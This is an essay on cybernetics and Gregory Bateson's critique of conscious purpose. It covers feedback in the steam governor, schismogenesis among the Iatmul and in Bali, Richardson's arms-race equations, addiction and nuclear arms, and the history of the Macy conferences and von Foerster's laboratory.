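# Second-Order Cybernetics and the Critique of Conscious Purpose

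## Feedback, runaway and the people who made the argument

Cybernetics is the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, such as engines, animals, families and forests. The field took shape in the United States in the 1940s, and the mathematician Norbert Wiener named it. Second-order cybernetics, which the physicist Heinz von Foerster developed in the late 1960s and early 1970s, treats the observer who describes or steers a system as part of that system. The anthropologist Gregory Bateson drew on the same ideas in his critique of conscious purpose. He held that people plan in straight lines, from a means to a wanted end, while the bodies, societies and ecosystems they live in work through feedback loops. He argued that such planning tends to damage the systems on which the planner depends.

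In *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*, Bateson (1972) traced the danger to the form of human planning, which machines amplify. He thought purposive thinking was at least a million years old, and he worried about "the addition of modern technology to the old system", listing machinery, transport, aircraft, weapons, medicine and pesticides. A pesticide can kill exactly the insects that a farmer wants dead and still do harm through connections that the farmer's plan left out. The better-known fear about intelligent machines is that they will acquire aims their makers did not intend, or ignore their orders. Building machines that do as people ask would address that fear, but it would not remove the danger Bateson described.

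### The steam engine governor

The governor that James Watt added to the steam engine in the late eighteenth century can supply nearly all the vocabulary the argument needs. Two weighted arms hang from a shaft that the engine turns. When the shaft spins faster, the arms swing outward and a linkage reduces the steam supply. In *Mind and Nature* (1979), Bateson reduces the machine to four parts, which he loosely calls flywheel, governor, fuel and cylinder. The flywheel drives the governor, the governor alters the fuel supply, the fuel feeds the cylinder, and the cylinder drives the flywheel. A change in any part therefore travels through the others and returns to affect the part where it began. A chain of causes that loops back in this way is called circular causation.

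The loop's behavior depends on how the builder connects it. If wider arms open the fuel supply instead of narrowing it, an engine running slightly fast gets more fuel, turns faster, and gets more fuel again. A loop that amplifies a change in this way is called a positive feedback loop, even when the effect is harmful, as in a vicious circle. If nothing checks the loop, the change accelerates, which is called runaway. Bateson's engine, connected this way, speeds up until some part breaks or the fuel duct can deliver no more.

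When the governor is connected properly, wider arms mean less fuel. If the engine reaches a hill, the flywheel slows, the governor spins more slowly, the arms fall, more fuel enters the cylinder, and the engine speeds up. This is negative feedback, in which the loop counteracts a change and so tends to hold the variable steady. One inverse link, where more of one thing produces less of the next, is enough to turn the vicious circle into a self-correcting one. Bateson writes of "one or more" such links, but strictly the number has to be odd, because two inversions cancel each other.

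A governor can fail even when it is connected correctly. Bateson recounts that nineteenth-century engineers told the physicist James Clerk Maxwell that they could not predict from a drawing how a governed engine would behave. Some engines ran away. Others swung back and forth around the intended speed without settling, and in some the swings grew. Maxwell, whose analysis dates from 1868, found that the engineers had not accounted for time. The governor responds to the speed at one moment, but its correction reaches the flywheel later, when the speed has already changed.

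Whether negative feedback steadies a system depends on how strong the correction is and how late it comes. Suppose an engine is running 8 revolutions a minute too slow, and each trip round the loop applies a correction proportional to the error at the start of the trip. If the correction is half the error, the error shrinks from 8 to 4, then 2, then 1. If it is one and a half times the error, the engine overshoots, but the error still shrinks, going 8, −4, 2, −1. At two and a half times the error, the sequence is 8, −12, 18, −27, and the swings grow until something breaks, even though every correction is in the right direction.

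### What stays constant and what has to move

A governed engine keeps its speed nearly constant by continually changing its fuel supply. If an engineer fixed the fuel supply, the speed would vary with the load. Homeostasis is the general term for keeping some variables within limits by letting others change. Bateson applied it to the human body, which conserves its temperature and blood chemistry, and also to societies and ecosystems. He wrote that all such systems are "conservative of something". Understanding one of them requires knowing what it conserves and which variables change to conserve it.

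Which variable triggers the correction also matters. In Bateson's example, the breathing reflex responds to excess carbon dioxide, which is relatively harmless, so it acts before oxygen runs dangerously short. A diver who learns to ignore the carbon dioxide signal can stay down longer, but may then run short of oxygen without earlier warning. Bateson concluded from such cases that a living system's controls should respond to something not harmful in itself. A population that only starvation keeps in check breaks this rule. The survivors are half starved and have already overgrazed their food supply, perhaps beyond recovery.

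Bateson took the governor comparison from Alfred Russel Wallace, the naturalist who arrived at natural selection independently of Charles Darwin. *On the Tendency of Varieties to Depart Indefinitely From the Original Type*, the essay Wallace sent to Darwin in 1858, starts from what is in effect a positive feedback loop, in which more birds raise more young, which then raise more young. Wallace reckoned that a single pair, breeding only four times in its life, would become nearly ten million birds in fifteen years, and he later corrected the figure to more than two billion. Since the number of birds in a country does not grow like this, something must check it, and Wallace thought the main check was food. Late in the essay, he argued that an animal with a serious weakness that no other strength makes up for will soon die out. His principle therefore works like the governor, which "checks and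 corrects any irregularities almost before they become evident".

Bateson called this the first cybernetic model and concluded that natural selection acts primarily to keep a species unvarying. The biologist John Reiss, in a comment accompanying an online edition of Wallace's essay, accepts the passage as a clear description of negative feedback. But Bateson's conclusion relies on only half of the essay. Wallace's main thesis, stated in his title, was that varieties can depart from the original type without definite limit. The two halves are consistent if survival stays constant and bodily form is one of the things that change to keep it constant. Bateson's claim is better in this version, which he also allowed for.

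### The people and the meetings

Gregory Bateson (1904–1980) was the son of the geneticist William Bateson and trained in biology and anthropology at Cambridge. Among the Iatmul people of New Guinea, he observed exchanges in which each side's behaviour provoked more behaviour from the other, and by the mid-1930s he understood that such exchanges could run away. He first encountered the idea of a self-correcting loop in 1942, at a conference of the Josiah Macy Jr. Foundation, where the neuropsychiatrist Warren McCulloch and the engineer Julian Bigelow were talking excitedly about "feedback".

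Margaret Mead, the American anthropologist, worked with Bateson in Bali and was married to him from 1936 to 1950. The American Society for Cybernetics lists both in the core group that formed at the 1942 meeting. After the war Bateson returned to the foundation to ask for a conference on feedback, and learned that it had just arranged one chaired by McCulloch. Ten Macy conferences followed between 1946 and 1953. Wiener and the mathematician John von Neumann met there with psychiatrists, physiologists and anthropologists, and Mead helped edit several volumes of the proceedings.

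Von Foerster joined the Macy group late and as an outsider. Müller (2000), in *A Brief History of the BCL*, describes him as a technician and inventor from Vienna who had written a small book on memory. After the book reached McCulloch, he invited von Foerster to speak at the 1949 conference. The group made von Foerster editor of its proceedings, partly so that he would improve his English. In 1958 he opened the Biological Computer Laboratory at the University of Illinois. The laboratory continued the Macy group's mix of disciplines until the mid-1970s.

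W. Ross Ashby, an English psychiatrist, wrote one of the field's standard textbooks, *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He had presented his work on homeostasis to the Macy group, and he was a professor at von Foerster's laboratory from 1961 to 1972.

Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela were Chilean biologists. Von Foerster visited Maturana in Santiago in the 1960s and invited him to Illinois. The laboratory published the earliest version of the theory of autopoiesis, their account of living things as systems that produce themselves, as an internal publication, and Varela's first important papers also appeared among its reports. Müller thinks Maturana and von Foerster worked in parallel and stimulated each other, and he warns against deriving one man's concepts from the other's.

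Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores belonged to a later generation and took part in neither the Macy meetings nor the Illinois laboratory. Winograd had become known in AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for a program that followed typed English instructions about a simulated world of toy blocks. Flores was an engineer who had served as a minister in Salvador Allende's government in Chile. They are linked to the others through Maturana, whose biology they used in 1986 to argue against the AI of their day.

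Most of the dates below come from the chronology of Bateson's life in Harries-Jones's *A Recursive Vision* (1995) and from Müller's history.

| Year | Event |
|---|---|
| 1935 | Bateson publishes his first essay on escalating exchanges between groups |
| 1936 | Bateson publishes *Naven*, his study of the Iatmul, and marries Mead |
| 1942 | Bateson hears of feedback at a Macy Foundation conference |
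| 1946–1953 | The ten Macy conferences on cybernetics take place |
| 1948 | Wiener publishes *Cybernetics* |
| 1958 | Von Foerster opens the Biological Computer Laboratory |
| 1968 | Bateson chairs a conference in Austria on conscious purpose and human adaptation |
| 1972 | Bateson publishes *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* |
| 1973–1974 | Von Foerster's course "Cybernetics of Cybernetics" sets out the second-order version |
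| 1974–1976 | The laboratory winds down |
| 1979 | Bateson publishes *Mind and Nature*, a year before his death |
| 1986 | Winograd and Flores publish *Understanding Computers and Cognition* |

### A group without a common doctrine

These people never formed a school. When Ashby presented his examples of homeostasis to the Macy group, Bigelow replied that the thing "may be a beautiful replica of something, but heaven only knows what". Maturana remembered the Illinois laboratory as a collection of separate studies connected through von Foerster, who could understand everyone there, though the others could not always understand each other. The main arguments are also separable, so someone can accept Bateson's warning about planning without accepting von Foerster's views on the observer, or the reverse.

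The group can fairly be called heterodox in its standing within AI and biology, though that does not settle whether its members were right. The name "artificial intelligence" dates from 1956, but the Illinois laboratory largely called its work "bionics", a rival name that meant analysing biological processes and then implementing them on computers. In 1959 Maturana was already on difficult terms with Marvin Minsky's AI laboratory at MIT. In the early 1970s von Foerster sought money for a system that would answer ordinary people's questions in ordinary language. According to Müller, one anonymous referee, who evidently knew the projects of Winograd and Seymour Papert at MIT, found the proposal "so incredible that I hardly know how to describe my reaction".

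The US Navy and Air Force had provided most of the laboratory's money. Around 1970 the Mansfield Amendment limited military research funds to work with direct military uses, and the laboratory had no such projects. It closed for lack of a sponsor, so its closure does not show that its ideas were wrong. But it had not proved its case in engineering either, since its work on computing with meaning produced prototypes but never industrial hardware or software.

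Even Brockman, Bateson's friend and literary agent, reports in *Gregory Bateson* (2004) that mainstream evolutionary biologists also took little interest in Bateson's work and thought it muddled. Harries-Jones found in 1995 that environmentalists had generally ignored him too, though they might have seemed a natural audience. Family therapists did read him. Through Bateson, von Foerster began lecturing at the Mental Research Institute in Palo Alto after retiring. Ideas of his that colleagues in Illinois had not accepted found their first large following among therapists and, later, management consultants.

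## Schismogenesis: how mutual reaction becomes escalation

Bateson called runaway between groups of people schismogenesis, meaning the growth of a split. Each party's reaction provokes a stronger one from the other, and the two become steadily more different or more hostile. Nobody has to want this outcome, because each party may only be responding to what the other has just done.

The term first appeared in "Culture Contact and Schismogenesis", a 1935 essay that Bateson later reprinted in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind*. He was replying to a memorandum on contact between cultures, and he thought it took too much of its framework from colonial administration. He proposed also studying contact between groups within a single community, such as the sexes, the old and the young, or aristocrats and commoners. He remarked that gravity is hard to study by watching houses collapse in an earthquake.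 Likewise, an observer can identify the forces at work more easily in these groups, which live together in rough balance, than in a violent collision between cultures.

### Boasting and submission

In symmetrical schismogenesis, both parties do the same thing. If one group boasts and the other boasts back, each can drive the other to boast more, and Bateson thought such rivalry would end in hostility and breakdown if nothing restrained it. In complementary schismogenesis, the parties do different things that fit together. If one group is assertive and the other submits, the submission encourages more assertion, which brings more submission. Bateson thought this relationship would break down too, because it distorts the personalities of people on both sides. His other complementary pairs were display with admiration, and care with helplessness.

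The two forms differ most in how people respond to weakness. In a wartime essay on morale, Bateson wrote that a symmetrical competitor tries harder when the rival looks strong and relaxes when the rival looks weak, while a bully does the reverse. He therefore advised American newspapers not to play down the enemy's strength, since reassured readers would slacken. This advice assumed that the British and Americans were symmetrical in national character and the Germans complementary. These were sweeping claims, and Bateson admitted that the German picture needed more investigation. The contrast between the two forms does not depend on them, and it also matters to the argument about nuclear weapons below.

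Bateson thought some exchanges do not escalate. Two groups that take turns selling sago, a starch from palm trees, to each other have a balanced relationship. If one always sells sago and the other always sells fish, the pattern is complementary, but their need for each other may steady it. Mixing in a little of the opposite pattern may also help. An English squire who plays cricket against his villagers once a year competes with them as an equal, and Bateson suspected that this eased their relationship far more than its frequency would suggest. A common enemy can also unite two rivals, though this starts a new relationship with the enemy that may itself escalate.

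By 1935 Bateson considered the nations of Europe far advanced in symmetrical schismogenesis. He saw the early stages of complementary schismogenesis in the new dictatorships, where a dictator's associates pushed him into ever greater pride. Leaders might in principle notice the process and cooperate to stop it, but he predicted that governments would continue to "react to each other's reactions rather than pay attention to circumstances".

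### The Iatmul and the naven ceremony

Much of Bateson's evidence for the symmetrical form came from the Iatmul, who had no chiefs. Their clans and age grades had almost no means of punishing their own members, so order depended on quarrels between groups. When a man defiled the ceremonial house of his junior grade, its other members were very angry but told Bateson they could not kill one of his pigs because he belonged to their grade. If he had defiled the senior house, which several grades shared, the other grades would have started a brawl and his own would have defended him. The age grades were themselves divided into two opposed sides, odd-numbered against even-numbered, though one might expect them to form a hierarchy.

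Iatmul rivals could keep the same customs or even become more alike. Clans grew more similar by stealing pieces of each other's mythological history, and when a quarrel split a village, the people who left to found a new one kept the same way of life. The word "schismogenesis" fits these cases badly because it suggests growing difference. Thomassen (2016), in *Schismogenesis and schismogenetic processes*, argues that the process is equally about "un-differentiation". He has a good case for the symmetrical form, since two countries in an arms race can become more hostile while their armies come to look the same.

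Relations between Iatmul men and women, by contrast, were complementary, so the society contained both kinds of vicious circle. *Naven*, Bateson's 1936 book, takes its title from a ceremony in which relatives celebrate a young person's achievements, such as a boy's first killing. The mother's brother dresses in ragged women's clothes and plays a grotesque woman, while female relatives put on men's finery and swagger. The ceremony reverses and exaggerates the ordinary roles of the sexes.

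Bateson had already noticed in *Naven* that a burst of symmetrical behavior could relieve a relationship that had become too complementary, but he had no account of how a society would apply such a remedy at the right time. He recalled in 1971 that writing the book took him "to the very edge of what later became cybernetics", but he lacked the idea of negative feedback. He added it in an epilogue to the 1958 edition, which the posthumous collection *A Sacred Unity* reprints. There he considered the naven ceremony as something like a governor. When rivalry among the Iatmul rises too far, it sets off an exaggerated display of complementary behavior, which brings the rivalry down.

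The occasions for the ceremony make this plausible, because a killing or another triumph is the kind of event that would inflate someone's pride. But confirming the idea would require a record of how intense the rivalry was before and after many ceremonies, and even a detailed description of the ceremony can't provide that. Bateson was cautious about what his Iatmul work had proved. In 1949 he wrote that ethos, his term for the emotional style of a culture, had helped him understand the Iatmul, but that this might be partly due to the characteristics of his own mind. He did not claim that the concept would work for other researchers.

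### Bali as a counter-case

Bateson thought Bali showed that schismogenesis was not universal. In "Bali: The Value System of a Steady State" (1949), which drew on fieldwork he and Mead had done there in the late 1930s, he traced the difference to early childhood. A Balinese mother would tease her child into excitement, then let her attention wander just as the child flung its arms around her neck. If the child had a tantrum, she watched with amusement or, if it attacked her, brushed it off without anger. Bateson thought that children treated this way learned to distrust any mounting involvement with another person.

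Adult customs had a similar effect. Two men who had quarreled could register the quarrel with the rajah's local representative and agree that whoever spoke to the other first would pay a fine or make an offering. This kept the quarrel at its existing level without reconciling them. Caste and rank in the village council were fixed, so nobody could compete for a higher place. People in one village told Bateson and Mead that the old wall and ditch around it worked because an enemy who came to fight would find the ditch, "and then there would be no fight".

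Bateson concluded that people do tend toward escalating exchanges, but that childhood training can prevent the tendency from appearing in adult life. This makes the hypothesis more realistic but harder to refute, because the absence of escalation in a society can always be attributed to training. A convincing test would have to measure the training separately and then predict which societies escalate.

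The essay also contains evidence against its strongest claim. Bateson writes in one place that he found no schismogenic sequences in Bali, and in another that they were rare. Village fines began small, rose steeply if the offender delayed, and became enormous if he defied the village. The Balinese kingdom of Karangasem set out to conquer neighboring Lombok in the eighteenth century, and Bateson concedes that nobody had investigated the psychology of that war.

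Colonial rule may also account for some of the calm. The Dutch completed their conquest of Bali in 1908 and had prevented wars between its kingdoms for a generation by the time Bateson and Mead arrived. In 1965 and 1966, when Balinese people who had been small children during the fieldwork were about thirty, soldiers and local militias killed tens of thousands of accused communists on the island. The killings followed years of national political conflict in which the army had a large part, so they don't show that Bateson misdescribed village life in the 1930s, only that the customs he described could not protect the island from escalation on a larger scale. The evidence better supports the conclusion that some societies have ways of stopping ordinary quarrels from growing.

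### Richardson's equations

Lewis Fry Richardson, an English mathematician and physicist, independently wrote down equations for a process much like symmetrical schismogenesis, and published them in 1939 in *Generalized Foreign Politics*. Let x and y be the amounts of arms that two countries hold. Their rates of change are:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = lx − by + h

The coefficients k and l measure how strongly each country reacts to the other's arms. The coefficients a and b measure restraints, such as the cost and fatigue of maintaining existing arms. The constants g and h stand for grievances or ambitions that would lead a country to arm even if its rival had no weapons.

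The reaction and restraint coefficients determine whether the race settles. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms and keeps it. The first country will then add k/a units, the point at which its extra restraint balances its extra reaction. The second country responds by adding l/b units for each of those, so one trip around the loop multiplies the original increase by kl/ab. The race settles if ab exceeds kl, because each round is smaller than the last, and runs away if kl exceeds ab, because each round is larger.

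Suppose both countries start with no arms, with a = b = 1 and g = h = 10. If k = l = 0.5, each country's holdings rise at the rate 10 − 0.5x, which reaches zero at x = 20. If k = l = 1.2, they rise at the rate 10 + 0.2x, which increases with x and so never reaches zero.

| Periods elapsed | Arms of each country, k = l = 0.5 | Arms of each country, k = l = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3.5 | 16.5 | 50 |
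| 6.9 | 19.4 | 150 |
| 10.4 | 19.9 | 350 |
| 13.9 | 20.0 | 750 |

In the runaway case, arms triple over the second interval and slightly more than double over the fourth. The doubling time approaches 3.5 periods (the natural logarithm of 2, divided by 0.2). Both cases have the same grievances. Reducing them would lower the level at which the stable race settles but would not stop the runaway one.

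One country can stop the runaway without the other's agreement, because the condition depends on the product of k and l. If the first country still reacts at 1.2 but the second reduces its reaction to 0.5, kl falls to 0.6, below 1, and the race settles with 37.5 units for the restrained country and 55 for its rival. A pacifist can point out that both are far better off than in the runaway, but a general in the restrained country will notice that the rival has more weapons. The equations do not include whether the rival would attack.

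Bateson took up Richardson's work in 1939 but used a simpler rule, in which A arms at a rate proportional to B's lead, or B − A. This rule by itself does not produce escalation. If A has 10 units, B has 20 and both are equally sensitive, A builds up, B runs down, and they meet at 15. In Richardson's terms, k equals a and l equals b, which puts the race on the boundary between settling and running away. The race accelerates only if each side answers an increase with a larger one, as in the case with 1.2. If each side wants a fixed margin over the other, both grow without limit, but at a steady rate.

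For the complementary form, Bateson reversed the sign, so that A's action depends on A − B. Under this rule a small lead does keep growing, because the stronger party becomes more assertive as its lead grows and the weaker party more submissive. When both rules operate in one relationship, they have opposite effects and can cancel out. Bateson wrote in 1971 that mixing the two forms "necessarily" reduces schismogenesis, but the necessity follows from how he set up the rules. We would need evidence to know whether real rivals compete less when they also admire or depend on each other, and the squire's cricket match is only an illustration.

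He also doubted that the curves would climb smoothly until the parties were exhausted. He thought that people in a contest often build toward a climax and then feel released, and that the hope of this release may keep them fighting when it would be more sensible to withdraw. He added that very few participants in modern warfare ever experience this release.

### The drinker's contest with the bottle

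In "The Cybernetics of 'Self'" (1971), Bateson applied the symmetrical form to addiction. Two men drinking together often match each other glass for glass. As one becomes addicted, his family urges him to be strong, and he takes up resisting drink as a new contest with the bottle. Bateson thought such a drinker's pride rested on the claim "I can" and needed a challenge. After some weeks of sobriety, the challenge is gone and his determination relaxes. Proving his self-control now seems to require risking one drink, so his success at staying sober brings him closer to a binge.

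Alcoholics Anonymous begins its program by asking members to admit that they are powerless over alcohol. Bateson read this as a change from a symmetrical relationship to a complementary one, in which the drinker stops competing with something larger than himself and accepts that he is part of it. He compared the panic of "hitting bottom" to that of a driver who presses what he knows is the brake and feels the car go faster. The drinker had believed that his conscious self controlled the whole system, when it was only one part of the loop.

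This is an ingenious explanation of relapse after success, and it makes sense of an admission that can sound like giving up. But the evidence is thin. Bateson relied on AA's publications and on a small group of hospital patients he had worked with between 1949 and 1952, most of whom had also been diagnosed with schizophrenia. He feared he had not helped them at all. He acknowledged that there was little direct data on whether getting drunk is a step into complementarity, and he did not claim that his account fit all alcoholics. Even if AA works as well as he believed, its success could come from company, routine or the duty to help other members.

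Treating the bottle as the drinker's opponent also stretches the concept of schismogenesis, since only one of the two can escalate. Bateson wrote in 1978 that billiard balls "do not respond to each other's responses", and he called this kind of responding the essential component of schismogenesis. A bottle does not respond either, so the loop has to run through the drinker's own pride and through his wife, friends and employer, who do react to him. Bateson allowed for this by writing of a "real or fictitious" other.

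### The nuclear arms race

Bateson wrote about the arms race as early as 1946, in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He held that rivalry between two nations slows when they accept some complementary elements, such as dependence or admiration, and speeds up when they reject them. His essay on alcoholism ends by comparing the drinker's outlook with that of a world divided into nation against nation and man against environment. He doubted that a species with advanced technology could survive with that outlook. In the late 1970s he was a regent of the University of California, which managed the laboratories that designed American nuclear weapons. He told his fellow regents that nuclear armament was an epistemological error, a mistake about how people know the world and their place in it.

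The historical record supports only part of this picture. Richardson tested his equations on the rival European alliances before the First World War and found that the yearly increase in their combined military spending rose almost linearly with the total. But he had only four data points, and the same line can appear without any reaction between the alliances. If each alliance's spending grows by the same percentage every year for domestic reasons, the yearly increase also rises in proportion to the total. Showing that countries react to each other requires evidence that a change in one country's budget causes a change in the other's.

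The superpower arms race does not look like a simple runaway. The Federation of American Scientists noted that by 1987 it was already the longest of the 13 arms races that the political scientist Samuel Huntington had identified in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries. If each period in the unstable case above were a year, 42 years would allow twelve doublings, an increase of about four thousand times. No economy could have paid for that, so something must have restrained the race. The two sides also did not always move together, since the American stockpile peaked in 1967 and then shrank, while the Soviet one kept growing until the mid-1980s.

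Some of the pressure may have come from inside each country. *Nuclear arms race*, an evolutionary analysis, argues that elites gain a disproportionate share of resources from competition between groups and therefore pushed the nuclear race far beyond what security required. The appeal to reproductive interests is speculative, but the political point does not need it. If generals and contractors profit from new weapons, a country may keep building when its rival stops. In Richardson's model, this would fall under g, as an ambition, rather than k. Public statements may not help an observer tell the two apart. According to FAS, Huntington thought a state that announces an absolute goal, such as an impenetrable defense, is more likely to be hiding something from its rivals than describing its real aim.

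Supporters of deterrence can object that nuclear weapons change the equations. Brodie, Wolfers and colleagues (1946), in *Atomic Power and World Order*, were already examining the bomb's effect on Soviet-American relations six months after Hiroshima. One argument in the early atomic debate was that once a country has enough bombs, more bring only modest advantages. A country that can already destroy its enemy then has less reason to match every new weapon, so k should fall as arsenals grow. On this view, an arms race is also more often a symptom of bad relations than their cause. Nations arm when they expect war, and slowing the buildup would not change that expectation.

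The harder disagreement is over what a rival does when it sees weakness. Bateson wrote that nation A in a symmetrical race will relax when it judges B to be weaker, but that A will go ahead "with hopes of conquest" if it sees the relationship as complementary. Unilateral restraint is therefore sensible toward a symmetrical rival but dangerous toward a would-be conqueror. Advocates of deterrence fear this second kind of rival, and nothing in the theory of schismogenesis shows that they are wrong in a particular case. But treating a symmetrical rival as a would-be conqueror also does harm, because the weapons built to deter it give it a reason to build more, and its buildup will then look like evidence that the fear was justified.

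## Conscious purpose as a partial view of a circular system

Schismogenesis takes at least two parties who react to each other. In the late 1960s Bateson turned to a single planner who pursues a sensible aim inside a system full of feedback loops. This planner may have no rival and mean no harm. Bateson made his argument in a London lecture, "Conscious Purpose versus Nature", and in "Effects of Conscious Purpose on Human Adaptation", his position paper for the conference he chaired in Austria in July 1968.

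A footnote in *Steps to an Ecology of Mind* dates the lecture to August 1968, which would make it later than the position paper, but this is almost certainly a mistake. Villon Films' *Dialectics Of Liberation*, a film archive's entry for the transcript, gives the date as 17 July 1967, and another Villon Films entry lists Bateson on a panel with the poet Allen Ginsberg two days later. The venue's history, Roundhouse's *The Dialectics of Liberation*, dates the congress to 15–30 July 1967. The book of its lectures, *Dialectics of Liberation* (1968), came out the following year, which may explain the error. The position paper is therefore a second, tighter version of an argument that Bateson had already presented to an audience of radicals.

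The argument starts from the idea that bodies, societies and ecosystems are networks of loops that keep potentially explosive processes in check. Consciousness receives only a small part of what the mind processes, and a person's purposes select that part, so the sample is biased. Plans based on it follow a few links of a circuit but miss how those links form a loop. Modern technology makes such plans powerful enough to upset the whole system.

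The argument also depends on consciousness affecting what people do, since a biased view that changed nothing would be harmless. Bateson believed that consciousness does affect action, but he wrote in the position paper that its effects were "almost unknown".

### Loops that hold growth in check

In the lecture, Bateson asked his audience to think of an English oak wood with perhaps a thousand species. Any species that cannot produce more young than there were parents will eventually die out, so every species in the wood has the capacity for exponential growth. They hold each other back through competition and mutual dependence. If somebody kills the thrushes, some of the populations the thrushes affected will grow exponentially until something else stops them. Bateson thought the same was true of groups in a society and organs and tissues in a body.

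The position paper also explains how a disturbance spreads. A system keeps one variable steady by changing others. Those others may belong to loops of their own, so further variables have to change, and the effects of the disturbance slowly spread. Bateson's example was Prohibition, the American ban on alcohol from 1920 to 1933. People still wanted to drink, so bootleggers appeared to supply them, and the police changed to deal with the bootleggers. By the time repeal came up, Bateson wrote, one could expect the bootleggers, and possibly the police, to want the ban to continue.

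He overstated the case when he described the supply of alcohol as constant. The economists Jeffrey Miron and Jeffrey Zwiebel estimated in 1991, from indirect signs such as deaths from cirrhosis, that drinking fell to about 30 percent of its earlier level when the ban began and then rose to 60 or 70 percent. The loop reversed about half of the drop, which is still negative feedback, but a reformer who only wanted people to drink less could call the result a partial success.

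In *Conscious Purpose in 2010*, a sympathetic restatement of the position paper, Guddemi (2010) notes that critics associated the word "homeostasis" with older theories that treat a society as a single organism, which rulers have long used to justify hierarchy. He recommends a looser reading, in which an ecosystem contains both kinds of feedback but need not have a clear boundary or one natural balance. This reading barely weakens Bateson's argument, which requires only that there be feedback loops a planner could disturb.

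It is harder to explain where the restraining loops come from. Bateson cited the British zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards for the point that food supply cannot directly limit a population of healthy animals. In a 1962 book, Wynne-Edwards had argued that animals use territories and social displays to keep their numbers below what the food supply could support. He thought this restraint evolved because groups that practiced it outlasted groups that exhausted their food.

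Most evolutionary biologists eventually rejected this explanation. Suppose restrained birds raise two surviving young each, greedy birds raise three, and offspring take after their parents. If 1 percent of the birds start out greedy, 37 percent will be greedy after ten generations and 97 percent after twenty. The flock may eventually strip its food supply, but greed will have spread long before then. Restraint can prevail only if whole groups die out and restrained groups replace them fast enough to offset this spread. George Williams and John Maynard Smith argued in the 1960s that this would seldom happen. Later theorists found conditions under which selection between groups works, but nobody can assume those conditions hold wherever a population looks stable.

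The same difficulty affects Bateson's 1970 claim that the unit of survival is the organism together with its environment. He was right that a creature that destroys its environment destroys itself, but it also destroys its more restrained neighbors, so they gain no advantage over it. Bateson came close to this point when he remarked that a mountain lion does not kill a deer to protect the grass from overgrazing.

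The lion does keep the deer in check, though, so loops can restrain a population without any animal practicing restraint. The premise holds in this form, but it does not follow that the loops are well adjusted. Natural selection can tune an animal's breathing, because badly tuned animals leave fewer young, but nothing comparable tunes an oak wood. Bateson told the London audience that "any monkeying with the system" would probably disrupt its balance. Ecologists would have to observe a particular wood to learn whether it is that delicate.

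### The television screen

Bateson argued that no mind can be conscious of everything in itself. He imagined a television set whose screen displays everything that happens inside the set. To report on any part, the builder has to add circuits, then more circuits to report on the events in those, and so on without end. He also claimed that each added report lowers the percentage of events that reach the screen.

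The claim about percentages is true only if reporting on a part requires many new parts. Suppose a television set has 100 parts, 10 of which appear on the screen. If reporting on one more part requires 20 new parts, coverage falls from 10 percent to 9.2 percent (11 of 120). If it requires only 3, coverage rises to 10.7 percent (11 of 103). Coverage never reaches 100 percent in either case, because the last circuits added do not appear on the screen. The regress therefore proves that consciousness leaves something out, but not that it leaves out nearly everything.

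Economy, which Bateson discussed in "Style, Grace, and Information in Primitive Art", is a better reason to expect consciousness to be narrow. An animal can let knowledge that is always true become habit and save its attention for what changes. A lion never needs to reconsider whether zebras are prey, but it must adjust its attack to the ground and to how a particular zebra dodges. Likewise, people see a chair in depth without access to the processes that produce the image. Bateson thought most of this unconsciousness was necessary, and he called it silly to wish that everything unconscious could become conscious.

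### What purpose selects

Bateson's argument depends on the sample being biased, since a small random sample can still be informative, as when pollsters learn a lot from a thousand randomly chosen voters. Suppose a farmer's action sets off a chain of six links, the first two of which lead to the result he wants and the last of which comes back to harm him. If he noticed three links at random, he would have an even chance of seeing the harmful one, and would probably find it if he looked a few more times. But he will never find it if he looks only at the links between his action and his goal.

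Bateson wrote that "very little" was known about how the mind selects what becomes conscious. Psychologists have since learned much more. In a 1999 experiment, Daniel Simons and Christopher Chabris showed people a short film of two basketball teams and asked them to count one team's passes. About half did not notice a person in a gorilla suit walking through the game. Expertise does not remove the effect. In 2013, Trafton Drew, Melissa Võ and Jeremy Wolfe asked 24 radiologists to search lung scans for nodules, and 20 of them missed a picture of a gorilla many times the size of a nodule.

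These results show that attention is limited, but Bateson's argument also requires that the task determine what people notice. Steven Most and his colleagues tested this in 2001. People tracking white shapes on a screen were far more likely to notice an unexpected shape if it was white than if it was black, and the reverse was true for people tracking black shapes. This is close to the bias Bateson described, since people tended to notice things that resembled what they were already looking for.

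More recent work suggests that the unnoticed material may not be lost. Makaela Nartker and her colleagues reported in 2025 that people who said they had noticed nothing unusual could still answer questions about the object's position, color or shape better than chance. Either they saw more than they were willing to claim, or they took in some information without being aware of it. In both cases, the boundary of consciousness is harder to locate than the image of a screen suggests.

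These experiments offer only limited evidence about planning, because they last seconds or minutes and the object people miss has no causal connection with their task. A planner can take notes, ask other people and look again next year. Purpose also does not select everything people notice, since a loud noise or their own name can break through. Guddemi thinks neuroscience has confirmed Bateson's view, and draws on the psychologist Bernard Baars, who compares consciousness to a lit stage. But the functions Baars assigns to consciousness include detecting errors, editing plans and passing information between parts of the mind. If he is right, people also need consciousness to correct a narrow plan.

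Bateson's main example of conscious purpose was medicine. Doctors want to get rid of polio, typhoid or cancer, so they study the short chains of cause that they can manipulate. When they find a cure, they move their money and effort to the next disease. He argued that medicine had therefore become "a bag of tricks", with very little knowledge of the body as a self-correcting whole. He granted that some of the tricks were very valuable, but the harms he listed included parasites that had become immune to antibiotics and a disruption of the balance of human population.

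His warning about antibiotics has held up well. The drug kills the susceptible bacteria, the resistant ones multiply, and the drug gradually stops working. The history of polio fits his argument less well. Vaccination has nearly eliminated the wild virus, although no one first understood all the systemic aspects of the disease. The weakened virus in the oral vaccine can spread among unvaccinated people and occasionally regain its power to paralyze. But researchers found this unwelcome loop and developed a more stable vaccine, because the problem threatened the goal they were pursuing. People pursuing a purpose seem more likely to miss consequences that arrive late or fall on somebody else.

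### The boxes in the garden

According to Bateson, people who plan from a biased sample reason in a straight line. They want D and know that B leads to C and C leads to D, so they do B. He called what they see "arcs of circuits" because it leaves out the links from D back to the planner.

Bateson illustrated this with a parable. Two intelligent apes, Adam and Eve, live in a garden and want a fruit that hangs too high to reach. Adam puts one box on top of another, climbs up and gets it. Guddemi recognizes this as a parody of Wolfgang Köhler's experiments on problem solving in chimpanzees. Excited by their success, the apes begin to do everything by plan and cast out the idea of the garden as a whole. Soon the topsoil disappears, some plants become weeds and some animals become pests. Adam has to work much harder and decides that God is vengeful.

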